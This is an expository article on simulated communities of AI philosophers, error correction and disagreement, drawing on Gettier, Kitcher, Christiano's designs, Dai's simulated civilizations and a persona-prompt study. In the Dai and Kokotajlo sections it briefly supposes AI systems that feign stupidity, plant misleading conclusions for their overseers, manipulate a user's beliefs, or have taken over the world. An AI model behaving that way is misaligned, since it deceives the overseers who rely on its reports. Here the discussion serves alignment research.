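# Simulated communities of philosophers and the preservation of critical disagreement

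## How a community of philosophers corrects its errors

A simulated community of philosophers is a group of AI systems, each set up to reason and argue as a human philosopher would. They read, criticize and build on one another's work under fixed rules. The idea comes from people who hope to hand hard philosophical questions to machines but doubt that one imitated philosopher working alone would be enough. They think human philosophers make mistakes all the time and that other philosophers find most of them, such as a rival with a competing theory, a referee, or a student who reads the book twenty years later. Community error correction is how a group finds and drops mistakes that its members would not find alone. It depends on critical disagreement, which is disagreement backed by reasons that people hold, defend and can use to change one another's minds.

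### Errors without experiments

Chemists can test a claim about a reaction by running it. Philosophers have no comparable experiment to settle whether lying is always wrong or what knowledge is, but they still accuse one another of fairly definite errors. An argument may contain an invalid step, where the conclusion does not follow from the premises, often because a word has changed its meaning along the way. It may rely on an assumption that its author did not notice making. It may also reach its conclusion by ruling out the rival views, but miss one that nobody had thought of.

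Philosophers can also make a vaguer kind of error, a bad trade-off between principles and intuitions. Intuitions are judgments about particular cases that strike people as right before they have any theory. For example, the principle that one should always save the greater number fits the common intuition that a bystander should turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. But it clashes with the intuition that the bystander should not push a man off a footbridge to stop the same trolley. A philosopher has to give up either the principle or the second intuition, and may give up the wrong one.

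A critic can prove some of these failings but not others. A logician can demonstrate that a step is invalid, and a missing alternative is hard to deny once someone has named it. But nobody can demonstrate in the same way that a philosopher has given up too much for a tidy principle, because two careful people who agree about every step may still weigh the losses differently. So when a community changes its mind about a trade-off, it is much less clear that it has corrected an error.

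### Gettier's three pages

The usual example of a successful correction is *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), a very short paper by the American philosopher Edmund Gettier. Gettier attacked the definition on which a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer had both published close variants of this definition in the 1950s.

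Gettier assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over through deduction. If S is justified in believing P, P entails Q, and S accepts Q because he has deduced it from P, then S is justified in believing Q. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and without knowing it, he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because he is right by luck. In the other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones turns out to be driving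 a rented car, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

The definition of knowledge as justified true belief failed because its defenders had assumed, without noticing, that when a belief is both true and justified, its truth is connected to its justification. They had neglected cases where the two are unrelated.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, almost all epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) came to agree that Gettier had refuted the definition, and they set about repairing or replacing it. One obvious repair adds a fourth condition, that the belief must not rest on a falsehood. Smith's belief fails this condition because it rests on the false belief that Jones will get the job. Critics answered with new cases. In one, a driver looks at a barn and correctly believes that it is a barn, but every other "barn" in the district is a painted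 front that would have fooled her just as well. Her belief does not rest on a falsehood, yet many philosophers deny that she knows. Reliabilists required instead that the belief come from a reliable process. Robert Nozick required, roughly, that the person would not have held the belief had it been false. He then had to deny that people who know one thing, and know that it implies another, can always come to know the other by deducing it, and within a couple of decades a dispute that began with a neglected case had become one about such trade-offs.

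The correction was still incomplete in 2020, when about a thousand academic philosophers answered a question on the analysis of knowledge in the PhilPapers Survey. About 24 percent accepted or leaned towards justified true belief, 32 percent favoured some other analysis, and 31 percent thought that knowledge has no analysis. Many respondents work on other subjects, and some of the 24 percent may understand "justified" in a stricter sense that Smith's beliefs would not meet. Still, fifty-seven years after Gettier's paper, philosophers had not agreed on a replacement, and a sizeable minority had kept the original analysis.

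The story itself has also needed correcting, because philosophers often tell it as the fall of a definition that had stood since Plato. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* calls this a convenient fiction and holds that the definition's attackers were the first to spell it out, in the twentieth century. The papers the entry lists on the mismatch between the story and the history run from 1985 to 2017, which suggests that a field can keep repeating a good story about itself long after somebody has objected to it.

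### Why the work takes a group

Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1868 that individuals cannot hope to attain the ultimate philosophy and that "we can only seek it for the community of philosophers." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) places Peirce, along with John Stuart Mill and Karl Popper, among the thinkers who made criticism between people central to knowledge. Popper valued criticism because it gets rid of false theories, while Mill thought it also improves the true ones and people's grasp of them. Gettier's paper was very effective at getting rid of a false theory, but it is harder to say whether it improved true theories or people's grasp of them.

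Mill observes in *On Liberty* (1859) that everyone is fallible but hardly anyone takes precautions against it. People who distrust their own judgment tend to rely on that of "the world", by which they mean their own party, sect or class. It does not bother them that an accident of birth decided which group that was. Mill's remedy is to look for everything that can be said against an opinion and answer what can be answered, after which a person has a right to some confidence in it.

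Mill exempts mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. On disputed subjects the truth depends on a balance between conflicting reasons, and someone who knows only one side's reasons cannot weigh them against the other's. A teacher who presents the opposing view together with its refutation tends to leave out whatever made the view attractive. Mill therefore says the student has to hear the arguments "from persons who actually believe them" and who will do their utmost for their side. Such people help to get an argument into its best form, and they look for an answer when the first version fails. Once an argument is written down in its best form, it is equally good whoever recites it. Where opponents of an important truth don't exist, Mill says that, as a fallback, one should imagine them and equip them with the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could devise. A simulated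 community may have to rely on this fallback, since its members defend their views because an instruction tells them to.

Mill explains why a person should want opponents, but he says less about how a community keeps enough of them once the evidence favors one side. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, took up that problem with a fable about the chemistry of the 1780s. Suppose that just before noon the evidence gives the old phlogiston theory of combustion a probability of 0.51 and Lavoisier's new chemistry 0.49, and that at noon an experiment reverses the figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all switch sides at once. Each chemist is rational, but the community is badly run, because nobody is left working on a theory that is nearly as likely to be true.

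Kitcher's worked model concerns two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. If n chemists use the better method, it succeeds with probability p₁(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p₁ is the method's ceiling, the chance of success with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly extra workers help. The other method has the lower ceiling p₂ and gets the remaining N − n chemists. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance is the sum, and the sum is greatest when

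n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

For example, in a community of 100 chemists, with ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3 for the two methods and k equal to 0.1, the chance of success is 60 percent if everyone chooses the better method. It rises to 89 percent if 53 choose the better method and 47 choose the worse one.

Kitcher argues that people who want the prize will volunteer for the worse method. If everyone on the winning method has an equal chance of the credit, an ambitious chemist will leave a crowded method for an emptier one, and the group settles with roughly p₁N/(p₁ + p₂) people on the better method. In the example, that is about two thirds of them, and the community's chance of success stays within a percentage point of the best possible. This arrangement can fail when a method needs a critical mass of workers before it yields anything, because no single person gains by moving, and a large community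 can get stuck with everybody on the same method. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg object more generally that the model is fragile. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of their project, says that slightly weaker versions of two key assumptions produce quite different behaviour. The model assumes that researchers know what everyone else is working on, but real researchers do not.

Philosophy faces a further difficulty. Kitcher stipulates that everyone can recognize whether a method's answer is correct, but philosophers usually can't. Dividing the labour will give them more candidate theories and keep unpopular ones under consideration, though someone still has to sort the good theories from the bad.

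Helen Longino argues that data support a theory only given background assumptions, and that if one keeps asking for the evidence behind those assumptions, one reaches some that have none. In her view, the only check on these is criticism from people who don't share them. She therefore sets four conditions on a community, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists: it must have venues for criticism; there must be uptake, meaning that the community's beliefs change over time in response to criticism; its standards for judging arguments must be public; and intellectual authority must be equal, in a tempered sense. Every perspective gets a hearing at first, but a person can lose that standing by refusing to engage with criticism.

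The Gettier case meets these conditions fairly well. The journal *Analysis* provided the venue. Philosophers shared the standard that a clear counterexample refutes a definition, and they did change their minds. Gettier had received his doctorate only two years before, but his paper still counted against Chisholm and Ayer. Longino was writing about science, but her four conditions do not require a laboratory, and Page (2025), in *Theology as social knowledge*, applies her account to theology.

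Critics have objected most to the condition of equality. If criticism works better with more perspectives, a community would seem to have reason to cultivate racist and sexist members, even Nazi race scientists. The common reply is that such people fail the test of uptake because they don't respond to criticism. Hicks argues in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values* that this reply is inadequate, and that holding odious moral views is reason enough to marginalize someone. The designer of a simulated community has to decide who belongs, which human communities rarely do deliberately.

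### The sceptic's side

A sceptic can accept this ideal but deny that philosophers live up to it, partly because of the influence of status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2013 review of research on peer review by Carole Lee and colleagues reported biases including prestige, nationality, language and gender, as well as poor agreement between reviewers. The review covers academic research in general, so it doesn't show how serious these problems are in philosophy, but there is no obvious reason why philosophers should be exempt.

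Some disagreements among philosophers never seem to end. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited to take the PhilPapers Survey in 2020, 1,785 completed it, and they could endorse more than one answer. On the foundations of ethics, 37 percent favoured virtue ethics, 32 percent deontology (roughly, the view that duties can forbid an act even when it would have the best results) and 31 percent consequentialism, on which only results count. On free will, 59 percent thought it compatible with determinism. In the trolley problem, 63 percent would divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but only 22 percent would push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Few questions come closer to a consensus, though about 80 percent accept the reality of the external world without sceptical reservations.

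Philosophers also seem to change their views little. Among people who answered both the 2009 survey and the 2020 one, most positions gained or lost less than two percentage points. The largest shift was 5.9 points, towards not diverting the trolley in the trolley problem. These are net figures, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out, but they fit philosophers' reputation for not changing their minds.

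Departments changed somewhat more. In comparable departments, non-classical logic gained 6.7 points, and invariantism, the view that the standard for "knowing" something is the same in every context, lost 7.5. The figures don't show whether better arguments or fashion caused this. Part of the change came with younger philosophers who had not taken the earlier survey, and who may have been persuaded by the arguments or merely have had different teachers. The respondents were also a narrow group. Four fifths described themselves as analytic philosophers, whose tradition is dominant in English-speaking departments, so Mill's warning about trusting one's own sect applies even where they agree.

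Error correction can work even where disagreement persists. Two camps can disagree for a century while each drops its worst arguments. Only 4 percent of respondents thought philosophy had made no progress, while 47 percent said it had made a little and 42 percent a lot, though they were judging their own field. The Gettier case supports the more plausible reading that philosophers are fairly good at catching invalid steps and overlooked cases but much worse at settling trade-offs.

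### Language models and copies

The proposals for simulated communities rely on language models. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, contrast language models with older reasoning programs, which apply rules of logic to a stock of sentences. A language model learns statistical patterns from an enormous quantity of text and produces new text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training stores these patterns in the model's weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed after training, however many conversations the model has.

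A prompt is the text a user supplies to get an answer. A persona prompt is an instruction to speak for a particular thinker or school, such as "answer as a follower of Kant". Researchers have used such prompts to simulate the PhilPapers Survey. Persona prompts don't change the model's weights. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take into account at once, including the prompt and its own earlier output. Text outside the window doesn't affect the answer unless somebody feeds it back in or the model learned it in training. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller, more selective body of text, such as one philosopher's collected works.

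Copies are members of a simulated community that run on the same trained model and differ only in their prompts, their memories or random sampling. In sampling, the model assigns probabilities to many possible next words and the program draws one of them, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Twenty copies share one set of weights, and whatever leanings it acquired in training, even though different persona prompts may make them sound like twenty people.

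### One imitated philosopher

Clay and Ontiveros want tools that could give a reasonable answer to a question like "What would Philippa Foot say about this?" They intend these tools as discussion partners for human philosophers and explicitly set aside machines that do philosophy themselves, so the humans supply the community. They also note that an advance by a single isolated philosopher is not yet an advance for philosophy, because the relevant progress belongs to the whole field.

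The difficulty is easiest to see in a community with no humans. A perfect imitation of Chisholm as he was in 1957, with his definition of knowledge in print and unlimited time to reflect on it, might eventually come across the case of the ten coins, as Chisholm himself might have. But making the imitation more faithful would not make this more likely, since a faithful imitation reproduces the unnoticed assumption along with everything else. Thirty copies of it would not produce Kitcher's divided workforce either, because they would all find the same approach the most promising. When they refereed one another's papers, they would also tend to miss the same gap.

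## Proposals for whole simulated communities

### One person with an unlimited computer

One early design starts with a single simulated person and leaves it to that person to bring in others. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, wanted to give a powerful AI a precise goal without first working out what is good. In this approach, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, the designers describe a process that would work out the right values, and the AI pursues whatever that process would recommend.

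The proposal starts with two mathematical objects, a description of a particular human brain and an ideal computer with no limit on time or memory. A brute-force search finds the description by looking for a model that explains scans of the brain. The simulated person can use the computer and think for as long as they like before writing a final program. This program outputs a single number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible, and the person can make the number depend on how the AI behaves. Nobody has to run the search or the simulation, because the AI only has to reason about what the person would probably decide, much as anyone can guess that the person would not want people tortured.

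In discussing *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, his short summary of the design, Christiano predicts that the person would probably begin by making a pleasant place to work and creating a community of colleagues. These colleagues might be copies of the person, emulations of other people (brain simulations detailed enough to think as they do), or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth.

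His readers doubted that one person could manage this. The founder would have to build the first colleagues, organize them into a productive society, and keep the society's values and the founder's own from drifting. Early choices about the environment would shape later ones, so two runs that began almost alike might end very differently. A decent founder might also refuse to simulate worlds like Earth because they would contain so much suffering. Christiano himself saw another way values could shift. A person who came upon an infinitely powerful computer would realize that they were hypothetical, and might then change their mind about whether hypothetical people matter.

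Another reader questioned whether the AI could reason about the person. If the designers replaced the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can in practice recover the original data, a computer with unlimited power could still recover the scans by trying every possibility, so the definition would work as before. But a real AI could learn nothing about the person from the hash. Christiano replied that the AI could use what humans already understand about one another, or ask them. He considered the design the first precise goal he knew of that was "not terrible", but had never thought it an adequate solution.

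Mitchell Porter, in *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* (2012), objected to the whole strategy. He parodied it as a program that hides everything difficult inside two magical functions, one that makes a model of a researcher and one that asks the model to solve the problem. Porter wanted people to do the work directly by explaining how humans make decisions, idealizing that procedure by its own standards, and building the result into an AI. One reply was that nobody had a workable plan for doing so, whereas handing over the problem at least gave people something to work on.

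Porter's complaint is fair, especially about the simulated colleagues, because how they would correct one another most needs explaining. A commenter on *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* was more constructive. Nobody yet knows how to specify the philosophy the simulated researchers would be doing, the commenter argued, so the designers should not over-engineer their world and should mainly look for safeguards that keep the research healthy.

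### Copies consulting copies

Christiano's later design, from 2016, is called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". A man named Hugh has a machine that answers questions by perfectly imitating what Hugh would say if he had such a machine himself. So Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. The design takes a person and a question, breaks the question into a tree of smaller ones, and returns the answer that the Hugh at the top gives after hearing from those below. If every Hugh asked three questions and the tree stopped four levels down, 121 Hughs would have worked on the problem.

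Christiano considered this his best precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he saw many problems with it. A version that could be built uses an ordinary prediction algorithm to guess what the person would say after consulting the same algorithm. Such a system can't be more capable than its predictor. The more guarded Hugh is about what he asks and believes, the more likely the system is to reflect his interests, but the less it can do.

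The copies in the tree can do a lot of work, but they have little contact with one another. Questions go down and answers come up, and two copies on different branches never read each other's work. Christiano has said that, if all goes well, one can think of the system as a human thinking for a long time. The extra time should help with mistakes that come from haste or from losing track of a long argument, but much less with mistakes that Hugh would make every time. He can ask a copy to play a hostile critic, but the copy shares his blind spots, as the thirty Chisholms would share one another's.

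### Carlsmith's ghosts

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagined a much livelier group while examining the view that a person should value whatever an idealized version of that person would value. He sometimes pictures his idealized version as a ghost that can leave his body, visit any time or place, and replay history with changes. The ghost has unlimited patience, but it works alone and isn't much cleverer than Carlsmith, who trusts it partly because it is so ordinary.

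He then lets the ghost copy itself, use any technology, and invite any human, past, future or merely possible, into its realm. It can create new kinds of creature and experiment on its own mind, while many copies watch over the one taking the risk. The ghosts can set up a parliament or a whole civilization. When they have done all they want to, they report back on what they value.

Carlsmith argues that the simulated community's report does not define what is valuable for him, partly because he cannot find a point at which to stop enlarging the community or extending its deliberation. Suppose that his true values are whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with ten more copies approving every step. A hundred copies, or a billion years, might expose a mistake that this group missed, and the same problem arises for any other limit. Letting the group choose its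 own procedures does not help, because this is like telling people who disagree about voting systems to settle the matter using the best one. A group's approval of its own methods is also weak evidence that they are good, since people who have been brainwashed may approve of the brainwashing.

Carlsmith therefore treats the ghosts as advisers. He would defer to them readily at first and less readily as they became stranger. Even if every version of the procedure gave the same answer, he could still reject it. Christiano, commenting on the essay, defended a more modest use of idealization, in which each version of a person approves the next small improvement. He expected this to help with the most obvious problems but not to settle the hard questions about which improvements are best.

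The argument about stopping concerns values and assumes that there is no independent truth for the simulated philosophers to discover. Other questions do have such a truth, perhaps including whether free will exists. For those questions, a simpler reason to treat a simulated community as an adviser is that it could be wrong.

One reader of the essay, worried about ideas that harm whoever learns them, proposed a precaution for the ghosts' experiments. A supervisor would send several copies into a locked room to pursue a dangerous line of thought, and would read their conclusions only if all of them passed a lie-detector test when they said they had found nothing hazardous.

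### Simulated civilizations, left unread

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has written for many years about AI safety and the nature of philosophy. He imagines someone who has vast computing power and an AI that tries to do what its user wants. This person doubts their own competence at philosophy, and either doubts the AI's too or fears that it could argue them into any conclusion. Dai asks how they could use the computing power to make philosophical progress.

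He suggests simulating many civilizations of different kinds, perhaps thousands or even millions, and looking at the spread of views their thinkers reach. Variety matters because the members of one civilization, however numerous, may all be prone to the same trap. Each simulated world has its own rivals, schools and successors. The AI stores the thinkers' conclusions and arguments unfiltered in a secure database, and nobody reads them.

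Simple programs then go through the database and collect statistics. Dai would like to know what percentage of civilizations think they have solved ethics, decision theory or metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophy is and how it works), how many clusters of answers there are to each problem, and whether particular kinds of mind or society tend to reach particular conclusions. These statistics might suggest which clusters are promising or relatively safe, but the user would still have to decide what precautions to take before reading any arguments. Dai doesn't specify those precautions, but adds that the simulations may supply some ideas for them.

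An invented example shows how the counts could be used. Of a thousand civilizations, 400 think they have solved ethics, and their answers form a cluster of 300 and a cluster of 100. Nearly all of the 300 descend from herd animals. The 100 have more varied ancestors, including herd animals, solitary hunters and creatures that live in hives. The agreement in the larger cluster may owe more to shared ancestry than to argument, so the smaller cluster looks like the better place to start reading, though it is hard to judge how much weight such agreement deserves.

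*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, an essay inspired by Christiano's 2012 design, helps to explain why someone might simulate a million civilizations but refuse to read their books. It describes the danger of searching all possible future worlds for one that meets a list of criteria. Unless the criteria are perfect, the search will sooner or later turn up terrible worlds that pass every check, and people who inspect such a world closely will find it irresistible. The same could happen with philosophical arguments, because a search through a huge library for the most convincing ones will turn up some that are bad. Dai's database avoids this problem at first because it is unfiltered. But he also mentions selecting civilizations that are especially good at philosophy, and any such selection brings back some of the danger.

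The simple programs' task may also be harder than Dai's sketch suggests. Counting the civilizations that say they have solved ethics is easy, though it mostly measures confidence. Clustering their answers is harder, because two civilizations may express the same theory in unrelated vocabularies, or use the same word for quite different things, as human philosophers do with "justified". A program that can recognize these cases has to understand a fair amount of philosophy, which makes it less simple and less obviously safe.

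### Why not ask the AI directly?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for his forecasts about AI, questioned whether the simulations were needed. He imagined an AI that has already taken over the world on its user's behalf and is waiting for orders. The user suspects that it could persuade them of several incompatible answers while saying only things it believes. It has also shown poor judgment about ethics. It said that only minimizing suffering matters, and when questioned further, it explained "suffering" as roughly "training loss", the measure of error that training reduces. Its reasons were simplicity and intuition.

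Kokotajlo said the traditional remedy is to have the AI predict what the user would conclude if they were a bit smarter and had more time. If the prediction depends on where the user starts, the AI should explain how and why. He took Dai to be proposing that the AI search the simulated civilizations for reasoning that might appeal to the user and present it as a long list. He objected that if the user can trust the AI to choose the reasoning, they can presumably trust it to do the reasoning. They could tell it to do ten thousand years of philosophy in styles they would accept as sound, and then report its conclusions.

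Dai answered that he didn't trust himself as the starting point for the traditional remedy, because he might be too biased or corrupted, and that many people and even whole societies might turn out badly if an AI extrapolated their values. He also said that his plan had been misdescribed, because it starts with statistics about how different civilizations reason and does not have the AI choose appealing arguments for people to browse. Asking a single AI to do philosophy would not produce those statistics.

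This answers the objection as Kokotajlo put it, but the user still has to trust the AI to run the simulations honestly and to decide what counts as a diverse range of civilizations. An AI that confuses suffering with training loss could easily choose a strange range, and the counts would reflect its choice.

Another participant wondered who would need the plan, since a civilization would have to be bad at philosophy, wise enough to know it, able to gather enormous computing power, and coordinated enough that nobody used that power to put an AI in charge. Dai replied that even very competent civilizations might want the simulations as an extra check. The simulations would use few resources compared with the universe's worth that a philosophical mistake could waste, and a civilization might already be running them for other purposes.

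In a separate discussion, a critic asked Dai why anyone would simulate a planet to steal its philosophy when they could copy a philosopher. The critic thought that people who have not solved philosophy should avoid adding complexity they don't understand. Dai answered that the ability to make progress may belong to civilizations rather than individuals, since philosophers depend on others for ideas and motivation. Dai added that people who wake up in an obviously artificial world would know they were working for somebody else and might try to deceive their employers, while people on their own planet would want the answers for themselves.

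Dai would stop each simulation before its inhabitants built AI, because an AI could plant a misleading "solution to philosophy" for the simulators to find. He thought the simulators could look inside every computer in the simulation, but the critic doubted that they could tell a stupid AI from one pretending to be stupid.

Dai also allowed for simulating a group smaller than a planet's population. If the designers knew enough about people, and perhaps about philosophy, they could create a large number of individuals and give them institutions that let them collaborate and motivate one another without going mad or running short of ideas. He considered this riskier in one respect, because the designers could build the wrong institutions as well as choose the wrong minds, which was already a risk with a planet. The group might then sincerely announce that it had solved philosophy and hand over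 nonsense. A community of language models is a group of this smaller kind, and its designers have to supply the institutions because it has no native planet.

### Grading each new generation

*Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay by Bentham's Bulldog for the research organization Forethought, describes plans that are closer to current practice. In one, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and developers use the grades to improve the systems. The improved systems then grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. If all goes well, each generation of AI philosophers is better than the last. The plan relies on the fact that people can recognize better philosophy than they can write.

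Graders are supposed to reward skill, not agreement, although an absurd enough conclusion may count against the reasoning behind it. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal Kantian may be no better or worse a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian, and if so, rising skill would never settle their dispute. If the first graders are too fond of tidy principles, they may also pass this taste on to every later generation, and nobody in that line of philosophers would have a reason to object. Running several lines with different starting points would help, as would Carl Shulman's rival plan of testing different styles of reasoning on questions with checkable answers.

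### Black boxes and white boxes

Dai's distinction between black-box and white-box approaches helps to sort these plans. In the black-box approach, an AI uses the minds of one or more human philosophers to solve philosophical problems, and its builders need not understand what doing philosophy involves. In the white-box approach, the builders understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm. Dai also allows for mixtures, in which builders with a partial understanding program an AI to learn the rest from human philosophers.

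The white-box approach would be more reassuring, because people could inspect the algorithm before relying on its results, but nobody has such an algorithm. Dai comes close to defining philosophical problems as those people work on with methods they can use but can't adequately explain. A black box avoids this difficulty by using minds that can already do philosophy. But when it produces something surprising, its owner has no independent way to tell an insight from a breakdown. Forethought interviewed Dai for *Could AI help solve philosophy* (2026), and one topic was whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future.

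Christiano's two designs are black boxes with one person inside, and Dai's simulated planets are much larger black boxes. A community of language models combines black boxes with explicit rules. Nobody can write down how a model arrives at an objection to Kant, but the community's designers have to specify who receives the objection, whether the Kantian must answer it, and what happens to the paper if the answer is poor. Those rules amount to a small theory of how philosophy corrects itself, and the designers can get that theory wrong.

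### The common loop

All of these remain proposals, and nobody appears to have built a simulated community of philosophers at scale. The proposals also concentrate on different parts of the work. Dai, for example, specifies how to choose the civilizations and how to read the results, and leaves everything in between to the inhabitants. A designer working with language models has to fill in the middle, which would probably look something like this:

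1. The designers seed the community. They choose the underlying model or models, give each member a school or a body of reading, and set a question.
2. Each member drafts an answer alone.
3. Members exchange drafts, under rules about who can read whom and when.
4. They criticize what they have read. Some may be appointed critics, whose job is to attack a position whatever they would otherwise conclude.
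5. Reviewers judge the revised papers.
6. The community publishes papers in a literature that later members will read. If only work that reviewers have approved can enter, the community has a review gate.
7. Fresh reasoners replace some of the members. This is turnover, and the newcomers learn the literature but did not write it.
8. After many rounds of steps two to seven, someone outside reads out the result by counting positions, testing the members or studying their arguments.

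Suppose a community is asked what knowledge is, and every member starts out believing that it is justified true belief. Somebody might think of a counterexample like Gettier's case of Smith and the ten coins while drafting alone, before hearing how confident the others are. A critic might find it, or a newcomer who has never defended the definition in print. A reviewer might then reject the paper for being only three pages long. If nobody finds the counterexample, or if it never gets past the reviewers, whoever reads the result will see a large community whose members almost all agree on a false definition.

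## Giving members different philosophical traditions

Human philosophers differ because they had different teachers and read different books. The designer of a simulated community has to create differences among its members before they start talking, since copies with the same instructions would mostly draft the same answer. The designer can do this at several levels.

| Method | What differs between members | What they still share |
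|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | The instruction each member receives | All the weights, and so everything the model learned in training |
| Reading lists | The texts in each member's context window | All the weights |
| Fine-tuning on a school's texts | A small adjustment to the weights | The original model and most of what it learned |
| Models from different developers | The weights and the details of training | Much of the same public text, and similar training as assistants |
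| Models trained on different corpora | Nearly everything the model has read | The general design, and any modern examples used to teach it conversation |

Persona prompts take by far the least effort of any method. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) points out that the weights of every current language model encode a facsimile of the world's philosophical literature, from all schools and periods, including popular articles and informal commentary. An instruction to argue as a Kantian draws on one part of this material without removing the rest. A persona of Chisholm in 1957 therefore runs on a model that has already learned from Gettier's paper. This can be an advantage, since a simulated Kantian can anticipate two centuries of objections. But the same weights also determine which objections the model treats as serious, whichever persona it adopts. A persona prompt does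 not change the shared prior, meaning the leanings that all copies of a model have before they receive any input.

### Simulating 277 philosophers

Several researchers have checked how much variety persona prompts produce. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) collected the public profiles of 277 professional philosophers and asked language models to answer 100 questions from the PhilPapers Survey on their behalf. Each prompt included the philosopher's institution, the place and year of their doctorate, up to five specialisms and up to eight other interests, but none of their views. Shi and Haupt converted the answers, which ranged from "reject" to "accept", into numbers between 0 and 1 and compared them with the philosophers' own answers.

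They tested GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three small open models, and their own fine-tuned version of one of these. Their main measure was variance, the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. It averaged 0.062 per question among the humans and between 0.026 and 0.043 among the simulated philosophers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the most varied answers of the seven models, but on ten questions it gave every philosopher the same answer.

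| Respondents | Variance per question | Strongest link between background and view | Variation covered by six components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human philosophers | 0.062 | 0.57 | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 | 30.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.028 | 0.71 | 33.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 | 28.0% |
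| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 | 28.9% |

The exact size of the gap depends on how one codes the answers. Shi and Haupt use a different coding on their project page and report 0.071 for humans and 0.020 to 0.040 for the models.

The third column of the table gives correlations, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. Among GPT-5.1's simulated philosophers, specializing in philosophy of biology had a correlation of 0.93 with believing that a person is a biological organism. The full survey of 1,785 philosophers shows no significant link between the two, and its strongest correlation between any specialism and any view is 0.29. Some of the stereotypes are partly true. In the survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason, but the difference averaged 69 points across the models.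 GPT-5.1 also seems to exaggerate the link between specializing in philosophy of religion and believing in God. Its correlation was 0.88, about three times the strongest that Shi and Haupt report for the survey, though they count this link as one GPT-5.1 got right because about 78 percent of real specialists are theists.

The last column comes from principal component analysis, which finds bundles of answers that tend to vary together. If a few bundles cover most of the variation, one can guess many of a philosopher's views from a handful of answers. Six bundles covered 22.4 percent of the variation among the humans and 28 to 34 percent among the simulated philosophers. The main human bundle combined questions about true contradictions, philosophical progress, possible worlds and uploading minds to computers. The main bundle for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consisted largely of questions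 about consciousness and the mind, with arguments for God's existence added in Claude's case. Disagreements among the simulated philosophers seemed to follow the boundaries between topics, which human disagreements cut across.

### What a best guess leaves out

These results look damning partly because of how the experiment was designed. Shi and Haupt set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, to 0. At that setting the program always picks the most probable word, so it gives only one answer for each profile, whereas real philosophers with the same profile disagree.

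The law of total variance says how much this matters. If Y is a philosopher's answer and X is the profile, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X]).

The first term is the average spread among people who share a profile, and the second is the spread among the profile averages. A model that gives one answer per profile makes the first term zero, no matter how much information about philosophers it has.

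Suppose that 20 of 100 philosophers specialize in ancient philosophy, and that 60 percent of them accept some view, while 30 percent of the other 80 do. If acceptance is scored as 1 and rejection as 0, the total variance is 0.230, of which 0.216 lies within the two groups and only 0.014 between them. A model that encodes these percentages exactly, but gives the most likely answer for each person, will show all 20 specialists accepting the view and all 80 others rejecting it. The variance drops to 0.16, while the correlation between specialism and view rises from 0.25 to 1. If only 40 percent of the specialists had accepted the view, the model would have shown everyone rejecting it, and the variance would have been zero.

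So a perfectly informed model could produce both of Shi and Haupt's main findings, the missing variance and the stereotyped specialists. The two don't always occur together, because on some questions exaggerating the gap between groups can add more variance than is lost within them. But profiles that list institutions and interests are weak predictors of most philosophical views, so most of the human variance probably lies among philosophers with the same profile, and a best guess for each profile removes it.

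The human data have problems too. The average philosopher answered only 19 of the 100 questions. If they skipped questions on which they had no firm view, the remaining answers would be more extreme than the whole group's views, making the philosophers look more divided than they are. The missing answers also weaken the comparison of bundles. About 53 people answered a typical question, and if they skipped questions independently, only about ten would have answered both questions in a typical pair. A correlation based on ten people is mostly noise, so even a perfect simulation would match such correlations only loosely. Some specialisms also had fewer than five people in the sample.

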